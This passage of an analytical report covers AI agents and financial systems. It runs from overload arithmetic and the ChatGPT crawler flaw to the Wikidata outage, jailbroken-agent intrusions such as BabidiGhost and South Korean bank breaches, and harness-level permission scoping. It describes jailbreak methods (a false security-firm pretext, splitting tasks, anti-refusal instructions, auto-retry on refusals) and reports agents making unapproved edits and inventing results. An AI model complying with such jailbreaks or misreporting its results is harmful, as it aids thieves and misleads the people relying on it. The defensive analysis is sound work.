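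A basic result from queueing theory, Little's law, makes it possible to estimate the effect. If $R$ requests arrive every second and each takes $s$ seconds to answer, the average number in progress at any moment is

$$L = R \times s.$$

A server can work on only a limited number of requests at once. Any more have to wait, and eventually they fail. Suppose a server can handle 400 requests at once. The next table shows the request rate that would fill it, and how many agent sessions would produce that rate if each made one request every five seconds.

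| Type of request | Seconds per request ($s$) | Requests per second that fill the server | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished copy of a page | 0.02 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Payment request, at the average UK response time | 0.349 | about 1,150 | about 5,700 |
| Long database search | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The volume needed for the long search is a thousandth of that needed for the finished page. A real bank spreads its work over many servers, so its numbers would be much larger, but the ratio between the rows would be the same.

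The owner of a service can also change these numbers. If the server stops any search that runs longer than two seconds, filling it takes 200 searches a second instead of 20.

Overload also tends to make itself worse. As a server slows down, each request takes longer, so $s$ rises and $L$ rises with it. Customers whose page doesn't load will usually try again, and so will many programs. An agent that repeats a call after an error adds to the load, even if nobody intends an attack.

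The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported in a post quoted by Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2025), that bots made about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. On those figures, the average page view by a bot caused at least 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as one by a person. A likely reason is that people mostly read popular pages, for which Wikimedia keeps finished copies, while crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) also visit rarely read ones. This difference arose without any attacker, and it would also apply to an agent that goes through a bank's website page by page to answer a question.

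### The ChatGPT crawler flaw

In January 2025 the security researcher Benjamin Flesch found that one request to ChatGPT could trigger a very large number of requests to another website. One of ChatGPT's interfaces accepted a list of web links, and OpenAI's crawler visited every link on it. Someone who filled the list with links to one site could make OpenAI's servers send that site a burst of requests (Flesch's advisory, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, 2025).

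According to Flesch, OpenAI lacked three ordinary limits. It set no maximum length for the list, so one message could contain many thousands of links. Its software didn't check whether several links led to the same page, and it didn't limit how many connections the crawler opened to one site at once.

In the formula, the fan-out was the number of links on the list. Flesch's demonstration used 50 links and produced 50 requests, many within the same second. Flesch called the amplification "significant" but didn't put a number on it. If OpenAI's servers had followed a list of 5,000 links, a sender who submitted one such list every five seconds would have caused an average of 1,000 requests a second. Nobody reported testing the flaw at that scale, so it is unclear how much traffic the crawler would have sent.

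The requests came from several ranges of addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI ran the crawler, so the victim would have seen OpenAI's machines and not the sender's. That made the flaw more serious, as did the fact that the sender didn't need an account or any action by the victim. Flesch scored the flaw at 8.6 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. The whole score came from the threat to availability, because the flaw didn't expose or change any data.

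Flesch tried to report the problem to OpenAI through its bug-reporting platform, by email and through its pages on the code-sharing site GitHub, but got no answer. Flesch also wrote to OpenAI's privacy and support addresses and received replies, apparently written by AI, that referred to an FAQ. Microsoft's security team answered one report with "case closed". Flesch also approached Cloudflare, which handled the traffic arriving at ChatGPT's website, but the platform that receives Cloudflare's bug reports declined to forward the message.

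On 10 January 2025 Flesch wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft had neither fixed nor acknowledged the flaw, and the advisory doesn't record a later fix. The account is one-sided, and the companies had at most ten days to respond, because Flesch found the flaw that same month. Many researchers allow 90 days before they publish. Even so, a company that sends this much web traffic should have a working address for complaints about it.

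Exploiting the flaw required no jailbreak, because ordinary software, rather than a language model, read the list and fetched the links. Better refusal training would therefore have made no difference, but a cap on the length of the list would have stopped most of the amplification.

### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

A 2026 outage shows how hard it can be to tell whether agents caused an overload. Wikidata is a free database of facts maintained by the Wikimedia community. Its Query Service lets anyone write their own queries, such as one that lists all French bridges built before 1900. Wikimedia can't prepare the answers in advance, so each query may require a lot of computation.

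The outage lasted from 7 to 11 May, although Wikimedia files the incident under 13 May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), a blog post that draws on Wikimedia's incident report, says the outage lasted just under 95 hours. At the worst point, half of all outside queries timed out. Six servers kept answering, but with data more than 20 hours old.

Scrapers, which are programs that collect data from websites in bulk, overloaded the database in one of Wikimedia's data centres, according to *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), a ticket on Wikimedia's public bug tracker, Phabricator. To protect itself, the database rejected some requests, including updates from Wikimedia's own software, so its copy of Wikidata fell further and further behind. The delay triggered another safeguard, which slowed down requests to the main Wikidata site, even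 though the scrapers hadn't overloaded that site.

On Friday 8 May the engineers took the affected servers out of service to let them catch up. When the servers returned, the delay began to grow again, and the engineers limited the most aggressive users. The outage still lasted through the weekend. The engineers had based their limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites, and at least one important scraper didn't stand out in it. On Monday they went through the service's full logs, found the scraper and restricted it. The rate of timeouts then returned to normal.

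The ticket doesn't explain why the sample missed the scraper, but a program that sends a modest number of queries that each take a lot of server time would produce this result. Someone who sends 10,000 such queries in a day would appear in the sample about 78 times, among the traffic of every Wikimedia site, so counting requests is a poor way to find them.

After reports that OpenAI's agents had interfered with other websites, Wikimedia looked for similar activity on its own sites. Its technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, published the findings on 5 October 2026. Wikimedia believes that agents run by OpenAI made "millions of automated requests" to its public interfaces, crawled millions of pages and sent "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to the Query Service, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Wikimedia said this traffic "may have contributed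 to a partial outage" in May. It also described unapproved edits and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, but found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

OpenAI's public replies didn't settle the matter. It gave no comment for Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026), a news report from the same day. In a Reuters story carried as Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. On 7 October, OpenAI told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that its ongoing investigation hadn't so far found that its activity affected Wikimedia in May (*OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов со сбоем в Wikimedia*, 2026).

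Whether the agents caused the outage depends partly on their query rate, which was low. If they made 500,000 queries, all within those 95 hours, the average would be about 1.5 a second. Eight sessions each making one query every five seconds could have produced that rate. The floods that Cloudflare calls hyper-volumetric deliver 500,000 requests in half a second.

Even 1.5 queries a second could do damage if each query took enough work to process or if they came in bursts. But if the agents spread the queries over several months, their share of the load in May would have been even smaller. Judging the effect would require knowing when the queries were sent and how much work each one caused, as well as the total.

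The Query Service was also fragile long before May. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes a similar overload, during which the engineers' usual tools again showed no obviously abusive traffic. According to Novaknown, scrapers took the service down completely in January 2026, and the service depends on database software whose developers abandoned it in 2018. In its incident report, Wikimedia blames aggressive scrapers without naming OpenAI, and it hasn't said whether the scraper the engineers found on the Monday was one of OpenAI's agents.

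Wikimedia's wording, "may have contributed", therefore seems about right, because the agents added load to a weak service that other scrapers were also using heavily. The outage is not a proven case of AI agents taking down a website, but the agents could have helped cause it even though they sent far less traffic than a botnet would.

Nobody has reported that a jailbreak was involved, and the damage did not depend on anyone intending it. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Deckelmann's warning that this kind of traffic can overload systems and shut out human visitors. The limits set during the outage also restricted some ordinary users. During the January attack, a hasty block had shut out a user whose program made only two requests an hour.

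### Agents and rented botnets

A good objection to worrying about these attacks is that someone who wants to flood a bank has little reason to use a chatbot. They can already rent a botnet, which sends far more traffic than a jailbroken agent and never refuses.

For a deliberate flood of a public website, the objection is mostly right. Renting an attack is easy enough that many people do it. Operation PowerOFF, a police action in 21 countries that Cloudflare mentions in its half-year report, targeted more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services. Most of the short attacks that Cloudflare blocks look like the work of such services. An agent session that makes one request every five seconds can't match their traffic. An agent with a shell tool could start a program that floods the site, but the attacker could run that program without the agent.

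Police action could slightly narrow the gap in traffic between botnets and chatbots. Cloudflare counted 251 network-layer attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second. It suggested that the earlier dismantling of four large botnets, including Aisuru, may be part of the reason. But new botnets are already appearing, and even if the number of hijacked devices fell by 90%, the remaining ones would still send much more traffic than most people could get from a commercial chatbot.

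A jailbroken model might help an attacker in other ways, for example by working out which requests take a particular server the most work to answer. A botnet would still send the traffic, but less would be needed, so a smaller and cheaper botnet might be enough. It is uncertain how much this would help people who couldn't have identified those requests themselves, and the traffic figures don't help answer that question.

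The objection also assumes a deliberate attacker, who could rent a botnet instead, but an overload can be accidental. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher had linked OpenAI's agents to tens of thousands of requests for a single news page at Vanderbilt University. The agents apparently weren't trying to disrupt the site, since their requests left data queries in a public log. Whether so many requests do harm depends on how fast they arrive. A single session making one request every five seconds would take about 42 hours to send 30,000, a load most servers could easily handle. At 1,000 requests a second, the same number would arrive in half a minute.

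OpenAI treats this kind of harm as possible. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended activity by its agents, and Novaknown lists impaired availability among OpenAI's criteria for sending a notice. OpenAI also sent notices for other reasons, so the number of notices doesn't measure the number of outages.

An agent can also reach systems that a botnet can't. A bank employee's assistant may have a login to an internal database that the bank never built to withstand a flood of requests. A budgeting firm's agent may hold a certificate for the bank's customer-data interface, whose servers would reject a botnet's requests. In both cases a small number of requests could be enough to cause disruption, particularly if each one requires a lot of computation, and they might bypass the filters that face the public internet. An employee could exploit this access through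 a jailbreak, and an outsider could do so through a prompt injection.

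## Intrusions into banks and payment firms by AI agents

An AI agent far too slow to flood a bank with requests might still get into its systems, because a break-in depends on access rather than traffic. Since 2025, attackers have used AI agents against banks, insurers and payment firms in several countries. Some jailbroke a model to do this, but others apparently did not need to.

### Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

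Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including financial institutions, technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

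The attackers jailbroke Claude by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing defences and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

Anthropic first wrote that the agent had made thousands of requests per second. It soon corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Thousands per second could overload a small, unprotected website. A bank would hardly notice the extra load from several per second, but that rate was still enough for espionage.

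Claude sometimes exaggerated its results. It reported login details that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations, which it could do because the attackers were using its own service.

A state-sponsored group presumably has its own skilled hackers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* cited researchers' warning that models with tools would eventually let people without advanced expertise automate attacks. A year later, a security firm described an attacker who seems to fit that prediction.

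### BabidiGhost

On 20 November 2026, the threat-intelligence firm SOCRadar published a reconstruction of BabidiGhost, its name for an operation run by a French-speaking criminal. The operator had left a server's home directory open to the internet, including the orders typed to an AI agent and much of the stolen data. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't*, which summarises SOCRadar's findings, describes an operator who couldn't find their own output files but still stole an insurer's customer database.

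Over nine days in November, the operator typed 1,801 orders in ordinary language, and the agent sent 5,779 requests to its model. In one order, the operator asked for 13 files of 1,000 customer records each, including bank account numbers, according to Faisal in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*. The agent wrote the programs that searched for weak systems, broke into them and copied the data out.

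The operator gave about 200 orders a day, with only about three model requests for each. The operator was therefore much more closely involved than the spies in Anthropic's report. The agent supplied the technical skill, but the operator kept telling it what to do next. Requests to the model averaged one every two and a quarter minutes, though the programs it wrote could send victims far more traffic.

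The operator ran the agent personally, using a ready-made harness called Hermes and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so no independent deployer could limit the agent's tools. The toolkit included a jailbreak, in the form of standing instructions meant to stop the model from refusing, and software that responded automatically when the model refused anyway.

After all this, only 41 refusals remained among the 5,779 requests, or 0.7%. That figure doesn't measure how often the model itself refused harmful requests, because the count probably leaves out refusals that the software overcame, and many of the requests may have been for harmless work such as tidying a file. But refusals evidently did little to slow the operator.

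#### What the agent reached

The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. Many were banks, insurers or payment firms, and others were betting sites, cryptocurrency platforms and municipalities. SOCRadar examined 14 targets in depth. The agent breached two of them, partly breached three, failed to breach four and only scouted the other five.

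The agent only scouted five of the targets, and it got at least partway into five of the other nine. That success rate may not apply to targets that researchers examined less closely, since they tend to look hardest at cases with plenty of evidence.

ThreatRoundup describes two thefts in detail, one of the insurer's database and the other of about 8.6 gigabytes of files from 13 town halls. Neither involved a bank, so Faisal's headline about the agent robbing European banks goes further than the evidence in the article. Banks may still suffer indirectly, because the agent collected account numbers along with names and contact details. Criminals can use these for direct-debit fraud or to pose as bank staff on the phone.

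Both thefts exploited old weaknesses. The insurer viewed its databases through an internet-facing dashboard and had left a flaw in it unpatched since 2023. The town halls' files were on a storage system that anyone could reach online and that had a weak administrator password.

#### What held, and what stopped the agent

The agent found the internet names of 49 bank systems but couldn't reach any of them, because the systems accepted connections only from approved addresses. It wrote 11 programs to guess its way into accounts that required a one-time code as well as a password, and all 11 failed. Checks on other firms' servers protected those firms by rejecting requests that broke their business rules.

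The jailbreak largely met the first of the four conditions for an attack, since the model complied. Address allowlists kept every tool from reaching those banks, so the second condition was not met. One-time codes denied the agent the access it needed, so the third was not met either.

Faisal reports that a cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts. If a server checks every request properly, trying more scripts does not improve the attacker's chances, even if an agent can write them easily.

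On 14 November the model's provider revoked the operator's API key, which gave the agent access to the model. Activity on the server stopped, but programs already planted on victims' machines no longer needed the model and kept reporting back until the next day.

### A second server and a longer operation

SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), published on 27 November, showed that the operation was much larger than it had first appeared. The report drew on evidence from the server where the agent had run, covering 16 October to 25 November. The operator was still giving orders 11 days after the provider revoked the key, and an automatic job was running the day after that.

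According to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers*, the new evidence included the agent's takeover of 1,093 of the 19,979 dashboard servers it had targeted, a success rate of about 5.5%. That rate would mean poor odds for someone trying to break into one particular bank, but it was enough for a thief who didn't mind which companies the data came from.

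For a company, the average matters less than whether its own server has the flaw.

The agent's recorded model bill was about US\$27. Even if the operator had spent all of it on the dashboard takeovers, each would have cost about two and a half cents, so the cost of the model was no obstacle. The operator also used at least 15 rented servers and a hijacked machine, which the bill doesn't include.

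The confirmed victims were again mostly outside banking. The agent got full control of a United Nations office's videoconferencing equipment in Kenya and of the central login system at a French local government body. It also stole data from a Brazilian state court and a Belgian company that makes waste-management software. SOCRadar found no previously unknown vulnerability in any of these attacks.

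The operator also ran a fraud campaign that delivered 7,647 emails in Belgium demanding a fake €52 fine and captured the details of at least seven payment cards. The card details came from people who trusted the message, so better protection of the bank's servers alone wouldn't have helped them.

ThreatRoundup rated the operator's skill as low in its first summary and low to moderate in its second. The agent invented results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only the intrusions that other evidence supported. This was a sensible precaution, since Claude had also given the spies invented results.

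### South Korean financial firms

The BabidiGhost evidence includes more attempted attacks on banks than successful ones. In South Korea, an attacker did get customer data from banks, apparently without jailbreaking anything.

The first breaches became public on 30 September 2026. A week later, the security company CrowdStrike confirmed in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* that the attacker had taken data. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) explains that ARTEX is an agent for penetration testing. Penetration testers try to break into a system to find its weaknesses, but they have the owner's permission, which this attacker did not.

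ARTEX has no model of its own. The attacker connected it mainly to DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and also used Claude Code. Claude Code is a harness that can run on other companies' models, so its use doesn't show that Claude carried out the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that some sessions used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. It is unclear which model ran the rest. Apart from the break-ins themselves, the attacker asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data.

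Coker's account mentions no jailbreak. The attacker's files included instructions in Chinese for the model on carrying out a penetration test, and the model had no obvious way to check whether the bank had agreed to one. It may have treated the work as legitimate. Lim Jong-in of Korea University told Lee (2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*) that some Chinese models also have relatively weak safeguards that anyone can alter.

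#### What the attacker took

The attacker got in through supporting systems, and there is no sign that they reached the banks' core systems. The entry point at one bank was a service that let loan brokers check on applications, and at another it was a mobile system for employees. Shinhan Bank reported that about 25,000 customers were affected, with details such as their incomes and loan limits exposed. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89.

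By mid-October the financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). This is a serious privacy breach, but small by recent Korean standards. Lee notes that a 2025 incident at the online retailer Coupang affected 33 million users.

Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Lee that the damage was limited because the supporting networks held only some of the banks' information. These networks were also less secure, which presumably made them attractive targets. Park reports that inspectors found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

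Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, told Moon that AI had supplied all the skills the attacker lacked, and that the attacks succeeded because the systems had poor security (*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, 2026). The attacker needed both those skills and poorly secured systems, and a bank can fix only the security of its systems.

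#### Outages and an unclear ending

Bot Mutiny, citing the news site BleepingComputer, mentions "system outages in some cases". This is the only sign of disruption in the Korean coverage, and it doesn't include a bank's name or the length of an outage. A bank may also take a system offline itself to investigate a breach, which customers would experience as an outage. The claim is plausible, but it isn't good evidence that an agent disrupted a bank.

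Some banks apparently kept the attacker out. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank saw signs of attempted hacking but confirmed no leaks. It is less clear what ended the campaign. The regulator ordered firms to inspect every system that outsiders could reach, and CrowdStrike exposed the attacker's servers. ARTEX's developer also stopped releasing public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Versions others had made from the published code remained available.

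The list of victims had grown to 20 firms by 28 October, according to Jun (2026), in *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims*. One of them, Daishin Securities, detected suspicious access on 17 October and found that it had lost the data of 38,490 customers. It detected the access ten days after CrowdStrike published its findings, so either the first attacker had continued or someone else had joined in. Investigators traced some activity to North Korean addresses but cautioned that addresses alone don't identify an attacker.

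### Other campaigns against banks and payment firms

In October 2026 Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, described a system of several cooperating agents built by CyberCartel, a financial crime group active since 2012. *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks* (Smith, 2026) gives the number of banks targeted, which may be higher than the number breached. BabidiGhost's agent also had thousands of targets that it never got into, and for some of them it only looked up the names of their machines.

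The CyberCartel case is still worrying because the group involved has more than a decade of experience in financial crime. It presumably already knows how to sell stolen data and move stolen money, so an agent would add to those skills. BabidiGhost's operator, by contrast, needed an agent to do almost everything.

The largest known theft in these cases was from companies that process card payments. According to SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026), attackers used AI agents to breach three of them and steal the details of 737,793 cards, along with more than four million records. SOCRadar again learned of the theft from a server the attackers had left exposed. The number of cards alone is more than seven times the Korean regulator's mid-October count of records.

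A bank can't judge its exposure from its own defences alone, because a payment processor may handle cards from many banks. If an attacker steals card data from the processor, each bank has to deal with the fraud and replace the cards, even though the attacker never touched the bank's servers.

CERT-In, India's national cyber emergency team, has warned of a more direct harm, unauthorised payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that attackers triggered them by abusing trusted business workflows. Such payments could be worse for the customer than an outage, since the money may be hard to recover. They may also be harder to notice than a flood of requests, because a payment sent through the normal workflow can look like any other. However, "AI-assisted" covers anything from an agent that sends the payment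 to a chatbot that helps write a convincing email, so the warning is weak evidence about agents in particular.

Other reports suggest that the method is spreading. Trend Micro identified two campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America in which agents took part from the first break-in to the theft of data. The two groups worked independently but used very similar tactics. In November, *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (Jones, 2026) described another campaign as the latest in a wave of attacks that use ARTEX and other penetration-testing tools. ARTEX's developer had stopped releasing it a month earlier.

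### Comparing the cases

The table gives the answers for the main cases. "Unclear" means that there is no firm evidence either way.

| Case | Jailbreak? | Who ran the agent? | What did the attackers reach? | Outage? | What stopped them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | The attackers, through Anthropic's service | A few of about 30 organisations | None reported | Anthropic banned the accounts |
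| BabidiGhost, 2026 | Yes | The attacker | An insurer's database, town hall files and 1,093 dashboard servers | None reported | Login codes, address allowlists and server checks at some targets; losing the model key didn't end the operation |
| South Korea, 2026 | None reported | The attacker | Supporting systems at banks and other financial firms | One unconfirmed report | Unclear |
| CyberCartel, 2026 | Unclear | The group | More than 400 banks targeted | Unclear | Unclear |
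| Payment processors, 2026 | Unclear | The attackers | 737,793 cards and over four million records | Unclear | Unclear |
| Indian payments, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Business workflows that trigger payments | Unclear | Unclear |

In the cases where the operator is known, the attackers ran the agent themselves rather than tricking a bank's own customer-service chatbot into attacking the bank. This is to be expected, since the bank sets that chatbot's limits. Attacks through a bank's chatbot may still be possible, and someone may have tried them.

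A jailbreak also did not always seem necessary. BabidiGhost's operator used one throughout, but the Korean attacker seems to have got similar work out of a penetration-testing tool and models that complied. If refusals are weak, or if the model treats the work as authorised, an attacker has nothing to bypass. Counting only jailbreaks would therefore miss some attacks that threaten banks.

The best-documented break-ins of 2026 relied on missing patches, weak passwords and neglected supporting systems, all problems that defenders already know how to fix. But defenders may now have much less time to find and fix them. Lim told Lee that human hackers would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on the scale that Korea saw within days.

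#### Theft more often than outage

Most of these attackers wanted data or money, and an outage would have got in their way. A thief copying a database benefits if the system keeps running and draws little attention, and a payment fraudster needs the payment system to work. The lack of outages therefore partly reflects what the attackers wanted, which makes it weaker evidence of what their agents could have done.

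Some intruders gained enough control to cause disruption. Someone with full control of videoconferencing equipment, for example, could normally switch it off, as could someone with full control of a central login system, on which a whole organisation may depend. An attacker with that kind of access to a bank might be able to shut down a service without sending an unusual amount of traffic.

Breaking into a supporting system doesn't automatically let an attacker disrupt the rest of the bank. The loan-broker service in Korea held valuable data, but if the attacker had disabled it, customers could presumably still have used the bank's app and cash machines. To cause a wider outage, the attacker would have had to get from that service to the systems that run payments or logins, and there is no public evidence that anyone did so.

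### How far to trust the evidence

Most of what is known comes from security vendors (CrowdStrike, SOCRadar, Straiker and Trend Micro), which benefit if banks fear AI agents. Anthropic has a different interest, since its 2025 report made its model look powerful as well as dangerous. These interests don't make the accounts false. SOCRadar had the attackers' own files, and the Korean banks and their regulator confirmed the thefts there. The numbers of stolen records are therefore more reliable than claims about how much of the work the AI did.

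ZeroFox, which monitors criminal marketplaces, criticised other security vendors for treating AI-run ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) as something any criminal could soon buy. In the third quarter of 2026, it found criminals buying jailbroken chatbots and stolen access to legitimate models, but no finished product that carries out the whole attack. Stolen access might explain how an attacker could recover quickly from losing a key, although nobody has shown that BabidiGhost's operator used stolen access.

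The known cases are also a skewed sample, because BabidiGhost's operator, the Korean attacker and the thieves who hit the payment processors all left their own servers open, and researchers found them. More careful attackers would leave less evidence, and perhaps nobody would know they had used an agent. As a result, the typical attacker probably looks less skilled than they are, and AI may look more essential than it is.

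Even an open server may hold an incomplete record of an attack. The first BabidiGhost server suggested that the operation lasted nine days and ended when the provider revoked the key, but the second server showed that this was wrong. In Korea, CrowdStrike linked the attacks it studied to a single address. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the country's financial supervisors had found 33 addresses connected with at least 12 countries. These findings may be consistent, because an attacker can route traffic through many machines. CrowdStrike may also have seen only some of the attacks.

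Failed attempts are even harder to count. A bank has to tell its customers when it loses their data but has little reason to announce a failed login. The banks behind the 49 unreachable systems may not know that BabidiGhost's agent looked for them. If only the successful dashboard takeovers had become public, the record would include 1,093 victims and none of the 18,886 other targets. Estimates of AI agents' success rate based on news reports will therefore be much too high.

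Successful intrusions by agents can also go unrecorded, either because the victim hasn't noticed them or because investigators find that a database was stolen but no trace of the agent that took it. This makes attacks look rarer than they are, even as the under-reporting of failures inflates the agents' apparent success rate.

It is also uncertain whether these attacks needed AI. Criminals were scanning the internet for unpatched software long before language models could use tools, and ready-made programs for attacking the flaw in the insurer's dashboard were already public. A determined beginner might have found and used one. The new element seems to be that one person could attack thousands of dashboards, a court, a United Nations office and a cryptocurrency exchange within six weeks by giving orders in ordinary language. Someone with that level of skill would have found it very hard to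 do all of this alone.

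## Permission scoping

BabidiGhost's model almost never refused, but its agent couldn't reach 49 bank systems that accepted connections only from approved addresses. Companies can put similar limits on the agents they deploy. Such limits follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its job requires.

Whether a limit survives a jailbreak depends on where the deployer puts it. Suppose a bank instructs its chatbot never to look up another customer's account. That instruction is only text in the model's context, next to the attacker's text, and the model may follow either. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that such instructions help some jailbroken models a lot and others hardly at all. But if the harness or the account database blocks the lookup, it fails even when the attacker has persuaded the model to try it.

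Some notation makes this more exact. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, write $C_t$ for the set of calls that a model proposes at step $t$, and *Trident* (2026) uses $A(P)$ for the set of calls that a policy $P$ allows. A harness that enforces the policy carries out only the calls in both sets:

$$E_t = C_t \cap A(P)$$

A jailbreak can put any call into $C_t$, but $E_t$ never contains a call outside $A(P)$. The deployer can therefore find the worst case by examining the calls in $A(P)$, without predicting what the model will do. This assumes that the harness has no exploitable bugs and that the attacker can't edit the policy.

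Deployers can't rely on the model to choose the safer of two tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30% of cases.

OWASP also advises designers, in its 2026 list of LLM risks, to expect that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency, a category that rose three places on that list, covers damaging actions regardless of why the model malfunctioned, so the same limits also reduce the harm from mistakes that no attacker caused.

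### From narrow tools to human approval

The simplest way to shrink $A(P)$ is to remove tools. OWASP recommends avoiding open-ended ones, such as a tool that runs any shell command or fetches any web address. If an application needs to write a file, its developers should build a tool that only writes that file. They should also disconnect tools they tried during development and no longer use. A narrow tool such as the branch lookup also keeps fan-out low.

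Even a narrow tool can do harm if the model fills in the wrong details. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay \$100 to a company called BillPay. Planted text then gets the agent to propose sending the \$100 to someone else. A check of the tool's name alone would allow both payments.

The ToolFence system turns the user's request into a permission before the agent reads any outside material. The permission fixes the tool, the recipient, the amount and the number of uses, in this case one. Ordinary code then compares each proposed call with the permission. It rejects the call with the changed recipient and a second copy of the genuine payment.

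Sometimes the user can't name the recipient in advance, because the name is in an email the agent hasn't read yet. *Trident* handles this with policy templates, whose structure is fixed before the agent reads the email and whose details are filled in later. If the user says "at most \$2,500", the model that sets the policy can lower the template's cap to that amount. It can't raise a cap or write a new template, so an attacker who fooled it would get no more than the loosest template in the library.

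Limits based on the user's request protect against prompt injection, where the user is honest. They do much less against a jailbreak, because the attacker writes the request. Against jailbreaks, the bank needs its own limits, such as a maximum daily payment.

When a tool has to contact outside addresses, the harness can restrict it to an allowlist of destinations. The travel assistant in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of guidelines for agent developers, may visit only web addresses that came from trusted sources, and none that it constructed itself. Such a rule is useful partly because an agent can leak private data by writing it into an address. The allowlist also needs to be specific, because a site that hosts pages from many people or forwards visitors elsewhere can defeat a restriction that looks strict. Network rules outside the agent can enforce the same list.

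Credentials need limits as well. In OWASP's example, an agent that recommends products needs to read only one database table, so its login should not let it read other tables or change anything. The database then enforces the limit even if the harness fails to. If the credential also expires after a few minutes, a thief who copies it has little time to use it. The harness can attach the credential when it carries out a call, so the model never has it and can't reveal it.

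A suitable scope is hard to choose in advance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that the authority estimated for a task can turn out too narrow or too broad. Too little authority presumably leaves the agent stuck. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. Security teams also have to check who the agent is acting for.

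If a bank's chatbot logs in to the account database with a company credential that can read every customer's balance, the only protection for other customers' balances is the account number in the tool call. A jailbroken model will write whichever number the attacker wants. If the chatbot uses the customer's own login instead, the database can refuse requests for anyone else's account.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a two-level policy, enforced between the agent and the back end. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and a separate policy for each agent can only narrow it. A bank's chatbot team could then make a mistake without giving the chatbot more access than the accounts team allowed. The scheme depends on the owner setting the maximum correctly and on the system identifying each agent reliably.

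#### Who approves, and how often

OWASP recommends that a person approve each action with serious consequences before it happens. Against a prompt injection, that person can be the user, who may notice an unfamiliar recipient. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and will approve the action, so the approval has to come from someone else, such as a bank employee.

The approver also needs accurate information. A compromised model could describe a payment to a criminal as a gas bill, so the harness should build the approval screen from the actual tool call and leave out the model's description of it.

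Frequent permission requests lead to approval fatigue. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But someone who has just approved 200 harmless payments is unlikely to read the next one closely. A bank could ask for approval only when a payment goes to a new recipient or exceeds a certain amount, and let ordinary code handle the rest.

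### A bank chatbot with three tools or one

Suppose a logged-in customer completely jailbreaks the bank's chatbot, so that the model writes any tool call the customer wants. The chatbot runs on the bank's servers, and the bank has built it in one of two ways.

The narrow version has three tools. "Show my balance" takes no input from the model, because the harness gets the account from the customer's login. "Find a branch" accepts a town and a day, and contacts one fixed network address. "Open a ticket" accepts a short message and puts it in the support queue under the customer's name.

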